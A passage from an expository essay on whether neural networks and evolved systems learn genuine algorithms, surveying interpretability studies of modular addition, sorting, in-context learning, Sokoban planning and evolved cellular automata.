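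The theorem proves that the agent's policy, meaning its full set of choices, contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues are clear that this doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every state and every stage of every goal would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything while it ran. The observer would do all the computation needed to extract the probabilities. By the standards set out earlier, the theorem is evidence about the information a system must contain rather than the steps it carries out.

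The theorem also doesn't require the agent to know the probabilities of rare transitions with any relative precision. An agent that cares only about the next state needs no world model, since Richens and colleagues prove that its choices can be perfect without putting any limits on the transition probabilities. They assume that the agent can see the whole state, and say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden facts. In a bandit problem, everything the player has to learn is hidden, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks of 2016.

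Real agents rarely do well on every goal, but this seems to be less of a problem. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested. Even so, a simpler version of the extraction procedure recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, as long as the agents did well on average.

Richens and colleagues suggest that the same pressure could have produced world models in nature. An animal that has to succeed at the first attempt, perhaps because failure means death, would need a world model even without special pressure from social life or scarce food. The proof requires success at only a small set of goals, but they are strange ones, such as getting food at most seven times in ten, and no animal's survival depends on them. More natural sets of goals may also be enough, but someone would have to show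 which ones.

### A bias towards simple outputs

Mutation may also produce some outcomes more often than others. A mutation changes a genome without regard to its effect, but the genome then goes through the fixed process of development, and many different genomes can produce the same result. If simple results take less information to specify, more genomes will produce them, and they will appear more often even before selection acts.

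Algorithmic information theory gives this idea a precise form. Imagine feeding coin flips to a computer as if they were a program. A particular program of $l$ binary digits comes up with probability $2^{-l}$. To get 1,000 alternating zeros and ones by flipping a coin for each digit has a probability of $2^{-1000}$. If a program of 100 digits can print the same sequence, the computer will produce it with a probability of at least $2^{-100}$, which is vastly greater. For many other processes that turn inputs into outputs by fixed rules, theorists have derived an approximate ceiling on the probability $P(x)$ that a random input produces the output $x$:

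$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(x)$ estimates the length of the shortest description of $x$, usually from how much a compression program can shrink it. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the process but not on the output. When $a$ is 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper bound on the output's probability. Complex outputs therefore cannot be common, although a simple output can still be rare.

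Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) applied this bound to evolution in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*. They argued that biological structures are often symmetrical partly because mutation produces symmetrical structures more often, and found the predicted bias in protein complexes, RNA shapes and a model of a gene network. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) gives a reason why selection might also favour simple structures. Physical constraints usually have short mathematical descriptions, and the arrangements that satisfy them best are often simple too.

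In a neural network, the weights take the place of the genome. Consider a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs. If we draw both weights at random, with positive and negative values equally likely, only six of the 16 appear. "Always 0" and OR each come up a quarter of the time, and the other four an eighth of the time each. Choosing weights at random therefore makes some functions much more likely than others. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a strong bias towards simple functions in much larger networks with random weights. This bias, together with the fit to the data, predicted well which functions training would produce.

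That helps to explain why trained networks often do well on new examples. But the bound depends on the complexity of the function, not of the algorithm that computes it. Counting and column addition produce the same table of sums, so the table's complexity does not make either method more likely. Even when a function has a short description, a network may compute it another way. The argument has a further gap for evolution, because Johnston and colleagues tested molecules and a small gene network, which are very different from the procedures a brain runs.

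Current theories of deep learning don't close these gaps. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about the field but call present understanding "primitive". The theory they see emerging mostly describes broad statistics of training. They expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability as physics complements biology, so researchers would still need to study individual networks to find out what they do.

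### Limits on firing and energy

The two limits that Whittington and Dorrell single out, non-negative firing and limited energy, could narrow the choice of algorithm. They acknowledge that many network designs can approximate almost any function, so in principle a network could solve a task with any algorithm. But firing and strong connections both use energy, so a system that must solve the task with little energy has fewer good options.

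In the first example, two neurons must represent two independent quantities, $x$ and $y$, which each vary evenly between −1 and 1. One neuron could follow $x$ and the other $y$, or both could carry mixtures, such as $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$. The mixtures contain the same information and vary just as much on average. But a firing rate can't go below zero, so each neuron needs a baseline high enough to offset its lowest value. Neurons that each follow one quantity need a baseline of 1, and their average rates add up to 2. The mixed neurons can reach $-\sqrt{2}$, so they need baselines of about 1.41, and it takes a total average rate of 2.83 to represent the same two quantities.

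The result depends on how the quantities vary together. If $x$ and $y$ are never extreme at the same time, so that their sizes add up to at most 1, the activity of the mixed neurons never falls below about −0.71. Their average rates then add up to only 1.41, compared with 2 for the separate neurons. Whittington and Dorrell make the same qualification in general terms and use it to explain when rewards distort the pattern of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around.

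This example is about how readable the neurons are, since mixing the two quantities need not change the algorithm. The "twisted XOR" task, which Whittington and Dorrell take from Jarvis and colleagues (2025), involves a real choice of method. It is exclusive-or with a hint:

| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ (the hint) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $\Delta$ | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | $-\Delta$ | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | $-\Delta$ | −1 |
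| −1 | −1 | $\Delta$ | 1 |

A network can ignore $x$ and $y$ and read the answer off the sign of $z$, which takes two neurons in the middle layer. Or it can use four middle neurons, each tuned to one of the four inputs. If $\Delta$ is tiny, the network needs large weights to amplify the hint. Whittington and Dorrell measure the cost of each solution by adding up the squares of its weights. After choosing the cheapest weights for both, they get

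$$\text{two neurons: } \frac{4}{\Delta} \qquad\qquad \text{four neurons: } \frac{8}{\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}}$$

When $\Delta$ is 0.5, the two-neuron solution has a cost of 8 and the four-neuron solution has a cost of about 5.3. When $\Delta$ is 1, the costs are 4 and about 4.6, so the two-neuron solution now has the lower cost. The costs are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. An experimenter could tell which method a network uses by checking whether each neuron responds to two inputs or one.

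Jarvis and colleagues had already found a switch at the same value of $\Delta$, but they attributed it to the network keeping whichever solution it learns faster. So in this task, we can't tell from the choice of method alone whether economy or speed of learning was responsible. The calculation also covers the strength of connections but leaves out the energy used in firing. Whittington and Dorrell say that nobody knows exactly what the brain minimises.

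They add that some neurons carry information in the timing of their pulses as well as in their rate, and that a network's design strongly affects the method it learns. On the same memory tasks, recurrent networks learn a method like one found in the prefrontal cortex, while recurrent networks with an added external memory learn one more like that of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. They also list details that probably don't affect the brain's algorithms, including dendrites, glia and oscillations, but they say this list is a guess.

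### When rules of thumb are cheaper

The four-neuron solution to the twisted XOR task is in effect a lookup table with one entry for each input. When the hint is weak, pressure to save energy favours this table over the simple rule of reading the sign of $z$. So neither pressure to save energy nor pressure for good results always favours a general procedure.

Whether an algorithm is more useful than a lookup table depends partly on how many cases a system has to handle. A table of sums for single digits has 100 entries and gives each answer in one step. A table for two-digit numbers needs 10,000 entries, and one for nine-digit numbers needs $10^{18}$. Column addition needs only the single-digit table and a way to carry, however long the numbers are. It becomes useful when there are more cases than the system can store, but not for an animal that never has to add two-digit numbers.

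The benefit of greater accuracy also matters. The one-press rule from earlier repeats a rewarded choice and otherwise switches. If one button gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, a player following this rule will, in the long run, press the better button three-quarters of the time. It gets 62.5 rewards per 100 presses, compared with 50 for random pressing and 75 for a player who knows the better button from the start. Counting wins and losses would bring more rewards but needs more memory. Selection would favour counting only if the extra rewards outweighed the need for extra neurons and the energy to run them.

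These arguments allow for both a single general procedure and many special rules. Dissected networks contain examples of both, and a single system can combine them, as English speakers do when they add "-ed" to most verbs and memorise "went".

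## What is found when trained networks are taken apart

Researchers dissect a trained network by working out from its weights and activity how it produces its answers, then changing something inside it to test the explanation. They have made the most progress with small networks trained on a single task. Most of these are transformers, which read a sequence of items, such as words or numbers, and process it in layers. Each layer starts with attention, which lets every position in the sequence collect information from other positions. It scores those positions for relevance and adds up their contents in proportion to the scores. A block of ordinary units then processes each position separately.

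### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3. Adding angles gives the same result. Each hour spans 30° on the dial, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3.

Transformers trained on this task usually store each number as a point on a circle, using the cosine and sine of its angle. To add two angles $A$ and $B$ in this form, a network can use two identities from school trigonometry:

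$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

For 7 and 8, the points are (−0.87, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.87). The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, the point at 90°.

If the numbers wrap around at $p$ instead of 12, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The frequency $k$ is the whole number of times we go round the circle while counting from 0 to $p$. The network scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

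With a single frequency, a small error can make a wrong answer score highest. On the 12-hour clock with $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and the answers an hour away score 0.87. With $k=5$, each hour takes up 150°, so the answers an hour away score −0.87, but those five hours away score 0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives the right answer 2 and the next-highest answers, two hours away, only 1.

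In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a one-layer transformer used this method with several frequencies. They were studying "grokking", in which a network quickly learns its training examples but fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly gets those right too. According to a review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they worked out the finished mechanism and then measured how much of it was present at earlier stages of training. The mechanism had been growing gradually the whole time the network was failing on new sums. The sudden improvement came when the mechanism was complete, and training then removed the parts that had memorised answers.

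### The Clock and the Pizza

The trigonometric method requires the network to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what a network learns when its attention can't do this. They trained two kinds of transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 59. One had normal attention and learned the trigonometric method, which they named the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight, so it could only average their two points.

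The network with fixed attention learned a method called the Pizza. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and the average of their points lies inside the circle, in the direction of 7.5. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their average lies in exactly the opposite direction, towards 1.5. The averages for all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the average. This requires absolute values, which ordinary units can easily compute.

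The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. When the circle has 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still give a weak signal. The score for an answer therefore contains an extra factor that depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$:

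$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the methods apart. They altered the stored points to leave only one circle, and compared the network's scores with both formulas. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, this network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular distances between $a$ and $b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The network with normal attention needed only three circles to get every sum right.

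These figures cover nearly everything the two networks did, but other networks were less tidy. When Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and the strength of its attention, the method it learned switched sharply between the two. Many networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel, and some arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve instead of a circle.

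The Clock and the Pizza may still be versions of a single procedure, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us split a large modular sum into smaller ones. For example, 7 + 8 leaves no remainder when divided by 3, so the answer on a 12-hour clock must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. The sum leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11. The answer is therefore 3, the only number in both groups.

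A prime number such as 59 can't be split like this, but the networks do something similar. Each unit that follows a wave is active for a loose group of answers that are close together when we count round the circle in steps of a certain size. Units with other frequencies pick out other groups, and the right answer is the one with the most support overall. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, including Clock and Pizza designs, and found that individual units in all of them looked alike once the numbers were relabelled to allow for frequency.

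They also proved that a network needs few frequencies if each unit follows a single wave. For numbers that wrap around at 59, their formula gives at least a 90% chance that five randomly chosen frequencies will put the right answer ahead of every other by a tenth of the right answer's score. For numbers that wrap around at 5,900, the formula requires nine frequencies for the same chance. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew in the same slow way as the wrap-around point increased, except that the simplest networks, with one middle layer and no learned code for the numbers, used every frequency available.

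The two groups disagree mainly about how much detail should count when deciding whether two algorithms are the same. If an algorithm is a series of steps on data in a particular format, the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, since one multiplies coordinates and the other averages points and takes absolute values. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that explore a network of roads in the same order but store their lists of places differently. Their broader description is more likely to fit another system with different parts, such as a brain, but it is less specific about the steps.

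Researchers had to fill in some of the steps afterwards. Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input through the block of ordinary units in the Pizza method, which established what the block does but not how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues took up that question in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), and describe the block as performing numerical integration.

It is also unclear why training finds waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequencies a network ends up with to its random starting weights. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the ability of waves to represent modular addition does not mean training must find them, and that earlier theories assumed waves when analysing the weights. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a different type of network,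 one that generates images, learned to add numbers shown as pictures and also combined waves by the same trigonometric identities.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) makes the bolder claim that a network contains the algorithm before it can use it. The experimenters trained networks on examples with so many wrong labels that the networks got only 0.40% of sums right. They then measured the position of the main wave in each unit's weights and used these measurements to build idealised networks, which got 95.8% right. The original weights therefore contained the necessary information, but networks that failed on almost every sum were hardly running an algorithm for addition. Part of the algorithm also came from the experimenters, who supplied the clean waves.

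### Arithmetic in language models

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and their method looks much less tidy. Nikankin and colleagues reported in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that several models use a "bag of heuristics". Individual units respond to particular patterns in the numbers and make some answers more likely. None of them computes the sum, but together they may single out the right answer. When a model adds 47 and 38, for example, some units might make answers ending in 5 more likely, while others make answers in the eighties more likely.

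*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives examples from Meta's Llama 3 8B model. One unit responds when the second number ends in 2, another when the first number has a 0 in the tens place, and another when the result ends in 6. The units belong to separate groups for the ones, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. In one layer, addition and subtraction shared 36% of the 50 units most closely linked to the ones digit, but only 2% of those for the tens digit.

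Separate groups for separate digits might suggest column addition, but units that recognise patterns are no evidence of a carry.

Switching these units off makes a model much worse at arithmetic but leaves many of its other abilities largely intact, according to the summary of earlier work in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026). This is evidence that the units contribute to the model's arithmetic, but it doesn't confirm the label attached to each one. Nikankin and colleagues also list units that affected the answers but fitted none of their heuristics. Unlike the formulas for the Clock and the Pizza, the heuristic account doesn't predict the score of every possible answer.

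The language model's method is closer to the one used for modular addition than it seems. "Ends in 5" is a statement about the remainder after division by 10, and combining it with a rough size is much like the procedure that McCracken and colleagues describe. The important difference is that in the small networks, a few waves cover all the possible sums evenly, so we can write down one formula. A language model has many specialised units that overlap irregularly, and it may get a sum wrong if too few of them respond to it.

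Training also favored a neat method in the small networks. Researchers trained them only on modular addition and often used techniques known to encourage a general solution. A language model stores facts, grammar and much else in the same weights, and its training data contains some sums far more often than others. The modular addition results are therefore weak evidence about what large models do, even on a closely related task.

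### Two ways to sort a list

Random starting weights can determine which method a network learns for a task such as sorting. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers from smallest to largest. At each step, the network has to write the smallest number in the list that is greater than the one it just wrote. One layer of attention is enough for this, but the researchers provided two.

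Researchers trained many copies of a network to sort lists, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then removed the second layer's attention from copies that sorted perfectly. Some still sorted perfectly, and the researchers call these single-stage networks. Others, which they call two-stage networks, got almost every list wrong, and few copies fell in between. When intact, the two-stage networks also sorted lists much longer than 16 items almost perfectly, while the single-stage networks failed on them.

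Longer lists are harder because their numbers are closer together. If we draw $K$ different numbers from 1 to $N$, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

With numbers up to 256, the average gap between one number and the next largest is about 15 in a list of 16 and only 2 in a list of 128. A single-stage network spreads its attention over several numbers just above the current one, on average about 3.6 at the length used in training and 8.7 in lists eight times as long. The later blocks probably choose among these candidates, though the researchers offer that as a hypothesis.

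In two-layer networks, the first layer mainly handles numbers that are close together, and the second handles wider gaps. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing one layer's attention onto a number they chose and checking whether the network wrote that number next. This worked nearly every time with the second layer, whatever the gap, but only for small gaps with the first layer, whose influence faded as the gap grew.

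The layers also work together. If the network has just written 250 and the experimenters force the first layer to attend to 270, the second layer usually attends to a number between the two. The first layer therefore seems to set an upper limit, which leaves the second layer fewer numbers to search. However, forcing the first layer to attend to much larger numbers never moves the second layer's attention far beyond 300.

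The researchers could also choose the method in advance by setting the relative size of the random starting weights in the two layers. When the weights in both layers were about the same size, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. When the second layer's weights were 30% larger, all 100 did, and when the first layer's were 20% larger, none did. A likely explanation is that the layer with larger weights learns faster at first, and if the first layer solves the task alone, training doesn't push the second to contribute.

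Every network that learned the task falls into one of these two groups, depending on whether it can do without one part. This doesn't mean we know the complete algorithm for either group. A minority of the two-stage networks need the second layer even for consecutive numbers, so the networks in that group don't all work the same way.

The link between method and performance on long lists is also less general than the title suggests. These networks had a single attention mechanism, or "head", in each layer. With two heads per layer, some networks still used only one layer, yet all could sort longer lists. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the pattern was reversed, and the networks that used only one layer did better on long lists. We therefore can't predict from a bias towards simple solutions which networks will cope with unfamiliar inputs.

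### Learning from examples in the input

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input while their weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. One theory is that attention carries out a form of gradient descent, and Johannes von Oswald and others showed in 2022 how a single attention layer could do this for a linear problem.

Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a rule $y = wx$, and the network has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. It isn't told $w$. A programmer could start with $w = 0$ and take one step of gradient descent on the squared errors, with a learning rate $\eta$. This gives

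$$w = \eta\sum_i x_i y_i, \qquad \hat{y} = wx = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

Attention can also compute the formula on the right. The new $x$ acts as a query, and attention scores each example by the product $x_i x$. It then adds up the $y_i$ in proportion to these scores. So a suitable attention layer gives exactly the same prediction as one step of gradient descent, although none of its weights change.

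For instance, with the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.2, the scores are 3 and 6. The sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, so the prediction is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is correct. But one step isn't always enough, and with only the example 1 → 2, the same layer would predict 1.2 instead of 6.

This calculation leaves out the step in ordinary attention that converts the scores into positive fractions adding up to 1. It also shows only that suitable weights exist. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) works through a more general version and also calls it an existence proof. The paper then shows that, for any weights, even random ones, adding examples to the input has the same effect on the output as changing the weights of the next block. We can write this series of changes as gradient descent, but the paper points out that the same is true of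 any series of additive changes. Since this description also fits untrained networks, it can't be evidence that a network has learned an algorithm.

In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues analysed the internals of transformers trained to predict simple sequences and found gradient-based procedures. They call the networks mesa-optimisers, meaning that the networks set up an objective from the input and then optimise it. Hubinger and colleagues define the term more strictly, requiring a search through possible outputs or plans. By their definition, a network that computes a single weighted sum is at best a borderline case. Von Oswald and colleagues only suggest that language models learn in the same way.

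Ordinary attention, with scores converted to fractions, gives a slightly different result. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, trained one-layer transformers to sort points on a sphere into classes from labelled examples. The trained networks' predictions closely resembled one step of a more flexible kind of gradient descent, in which nearby examples count for much more than distant ones and the learning rate depends on the input. Written out, the main part of the formula is

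$$\sum_i y_i\,\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $y_i$ is the label of an example and $s_i$ measures how similar that example is to the new point.

This is also the formula for a vote among the examples, weighted by similarity. So for a single step, "gradient descent" and "look up the most similar examples" can describe the same calculation. With more steps they differ, because a second step of gradient descent needs the errors left over from the first, and a vote doesn't produce any. An experimenter could try to tell them apart by looking for those errors inside the network and altering them.

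Transformers with the same small architecture can learn in several ways. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer networks to predict sequences of ten symbols. A fixed set of rules generated the sequences, and each rule gave the probability of each symbol given the one before it. The network used one of four strategies, depending on the number of rules and the length of training.

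| | Uses how common each symbol is | Uses which symbol follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the pattern from the sequence itself | Predicts common symbols | Predicts what followed the current symbol earlier |
| Identifies a rule memorised in training | Recognises the rule from the mix of symbols | Recognises the rule from pairs of symbols |

To find the mechanism behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. Two of the mechanisms are very different. One, known as an induction head, predicts the next symbol from what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. The network's first layer marks every position with the symbol before it, and the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and collects whatever came next. The other mechanism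 recognises a memorised rule from pairs of symbols. The second layer combines information from the whole sequence into a summary, which later units use to retrieve the rule's probabilities. When the researchers kept only the connections in these mechanisms, with minor alterations, the networks retained much of their performance, so the mechanisms explain much but not all of how the networks make predictions.

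The network memorised the rules when it was trained on only a few, but when trained on many it learned to work out the pattern from the sequence, which also worked for rules absent from its training. With an intermediate number of rules, it learned the general strategy first and later switched to memorising. Dissecting a network at only one point in training could therefore miss a strategy that it used earlier or would use later.

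We know much less about how large language models learn from examples. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) tested three models on six text classification tasks. It compared their answers with those of two standard methods given the same examples: logistic regression, which is based on gradient descent, and nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among similar examples. When the examples were relevant to the new text, the models' answers agreed well with both methods, and slightly better with nearest neighbours. When the examples were less relevant, the models often did better than either method. On film reviews with ten examples, GPT-4o-mini got 92% right, compared with 72% for nearest neighbours and 73% for logistic regression. GPT-4o-mini was just as accurate with a single example, so most of its success must have come from its earlier training.

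These comparisons cover only the models' answers, not the steps that produce them. Narnoli and Surdeanu also describe several objections to the theory that language models use gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues (2024) found only a weak correlation between learning from examples in the prompt and gradient descent, and found that information moves through the model differently in the two processes. Shen and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the theory's hand-constructed weights have different properties from the weights of real models. Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that transformers use a faster method, similar to Newton's, which takes the curvature of the loss into account. We can reasonably say that some small transformers have learned a step of gradient descent, but not that language models learn from examples this way.

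### Plans in a box-pushing game

The best evidence that a network has learned to search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network called DRC to play it. They used model-free reinforcement learning, so they gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its moves. It still played well, and it solved 4.7% more puzzles with extra time to process the starting position.

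Methods other than planning might also benefit from extra time, so this didn't establish that the network plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They trained simple decoders to read from the network's activity the direction in which the player would next push a box off each square of the board. These decoders were far more accurate than decoders given only the board. Across the whole board, the predictions formed routes that started at the boxes and at the targets and grew until they met. Some routes changed when they ran into a problem. The routes also became more accurate if the network had extra time before its first move.

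The researchers then tried to change the plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that the decoders' pattern for "never" appeared along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction appeared at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the player walk the long route in 98.8% of tests and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The decoded plans therefore influence what the network does.

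Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that decoders weren't necessary. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, which are grids of activity that match the layout of the board. Many channels stand for a single direction. If the channel for "push right" is active at a square, the network will push a box to the right when it reaches that square. Separate channels hold earlier and later moves, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

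The network builds a plan in several steps, which the researchers traced in its weights:

1. The network reads the board and activates channels next to the boxes and targets.
2. In each round of processing, the weights extend every path by a square or so, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines, and paths turn mainly when they can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same weights pass this back along the path and erase its last few steps, which gives another route a chance to develop.
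4. If two directions compete at one square, the more active one suppresses the other.

The interventions support this account. The 59 channels that hold paths were responsible for most of the long-term planning. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from earlier moves, the proportion of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random. When they altered the channels for moving boxes to represent a different move, the network made that move 86.3% of the time. Altering the channels for the player's own movements worked less often, 53.2% of the time, partly because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

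They also removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active, as the account predicts. In another test, they strengthened the path-extending weights by 40%, and the network solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The main analysis covers one network, but the researchers found the same basic parts in four others that they trained separately.

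The explanation is partial. No meaning was found for 21 of the 96 channels, and the description of the weights relies on averages and idealised patterns, from which individual connections often differ. The explanation covers the main way the network makes plans, but it doesn't include an algorithm that reproduces the network's every move.

This process can fairly be called search, because the network develops alternative routes internally before it moves, extends them from both ends, discards those that fail and chooses one of the rest. It updates all parts of the board at once, and each square responds mainly to its neighbours. A textbook search program, by contrast, would usually examine complete positions and keep a list of those it still had to try.

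Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, which also requires an explicit objective inside the network. They argue that the strength of activity along a path serves as this objective, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the network follows the path with stronger activity. But training also penalised each move slightly, and the activity along a path doesn't reflect the path's length. The network usually takes shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The evidence for search is therefore stronger than the evidence for an explicit objective.

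The network's design probably helped it learn to plan. Its channels have the same layout as the board, and it repeats the same local calculation at every square, which is well suited to extending a path one step at a time. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man. They consider it an open question whether a network without such a convenient design would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

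## Algorithms produced by selection

Selection, unlike gradient descent, doesn't calculate which changes would help, so it might produce a collection of separate tricks instead of an algorithm. Simulations are a good place to check, because researchers can save every ancestor and examine it later.

### A majority vote without counting

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, that all follow the same rule. At every step, the rule sets each cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its nearest neighbours. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* describes how Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das evolved such rules in the 1990s to find the majority colour in a ring of 149 cells. Within 298 steps, every cell has to turn the colour that most cells had at the start. An ordinary program would count the black cells, but here each cell's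 next colour can depend only on its own colour and those of the three cells on either side.

The obvious rule, in which each cell copies the majority of the seven cells in its neighborhood, never succeeded in tests. It produces black and white patches, and the boundaries between them stay fixed. To succeed, the cells have to compare patches that are much larger than their neighborhoods.

Seven cells can form 128 patterns, and a rule lists the next colour for each, so there are $2^{128}$ possible rules. The researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates selection. It began with 100 random rules and scored each on 100 starting rows. It then kept the best 20 rules and filled the other 80 places with their offspring. Each offspring took the first part of its list from one parent and the rest from another, with about two random changes. The researchers did 300 runs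 of 100 generations each.

| Strategy | Runs | Correct with 149 cells | Correct with 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always give the same answer | 11 | 50% | 50% |
| Give one answer unless the row has a long block of the other colour, then expand that block | 280 | 64–66% | 50% |
| Compare patches by means of moving boundaries | 9 | 77–78% | 64–73% |

The percentages come from two examples of each strategy, tested on random rows in which the colours are almost equally common. Expanding a block is a rule of thumb, because seven consecutive black cells are more likely in a mostly black row, but a long row will probably contain such a block anyway. During evolution this strategy typically scored about 90%, because many of the starting rows were lopsided and therefore easy, and most runs never produced a better strategy.

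### How moving boundaries compare sizes

Under the most successful rule that Crutchfield and colleagues analysed, black and white patches form within the first few steps. A boundary with black on its left and white on its right stays still. Where white is on the left and black on the right, a checkerboard pattern appears and spreads in both directions at one cell per step. If the ring contains 60 white cells followed by 89 black ones, the checkerboard crosses the white patch in about 60 steps, before it has crossed the black one.

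1. The checkerboard starts where white meets black. Its left edge moves through the white patch and its right edge through the black patch.
2. After 60 steps, the left edge reaches the far end of the white patch. No white cells remain outside the checkerboard, but 29 black ones do.
3. The left edge collides with the stationary boundary there. This creates a new edge with black behind it, which moves right across the checkerboard at three cells per step.
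4. The checkerboard is now 120 cells wide, and its right edge is still moving away at one cell per step. The new edge gains two cells per step, so it catches up after another 60 steps, and the whole ring is black.

If the white patch were larger, the right edge would finish first and the ring would turn white. The time an edge takes to cross a patch therefore represents the patch's size. Most starting rows produce many patches, so this comparison happens in several places at once, then repeats over longer distances among the patches that survive.

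To find this mechanism, Crutchfield and colleagues wrote a filter that blanks out plain white, plain black and checkerboard regions. This leaves a set of lines, which they call particles. They catalogued six kinds of particle, recording the speed of each kind that lasts and the result of each collision between two particles.

The same method also finds particles in an automaton that nobody selected for any task. Those particles move at random and destroy each other in pairs, so the presence of particles doesn't show that an automaton runs an algorithm. A simulation of the particles alone, based on the catalogue and the frequency of each particle in the real automaton, gives better evidence. It predicted that the rule would get 77.5% of rows right, which is exactly the measured figure. For five of the rule's ancestors, the predictions were within six percentage points.

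The particles also explain individual mistakes. In another of the nine rules, the two edges approach the counterpart of the stationary boundary at different speeds. One starting row developed into a patch of 85 black cells next to a patch of 64 white ones, but the black patch was cut off first and the ring wrongly turned white.

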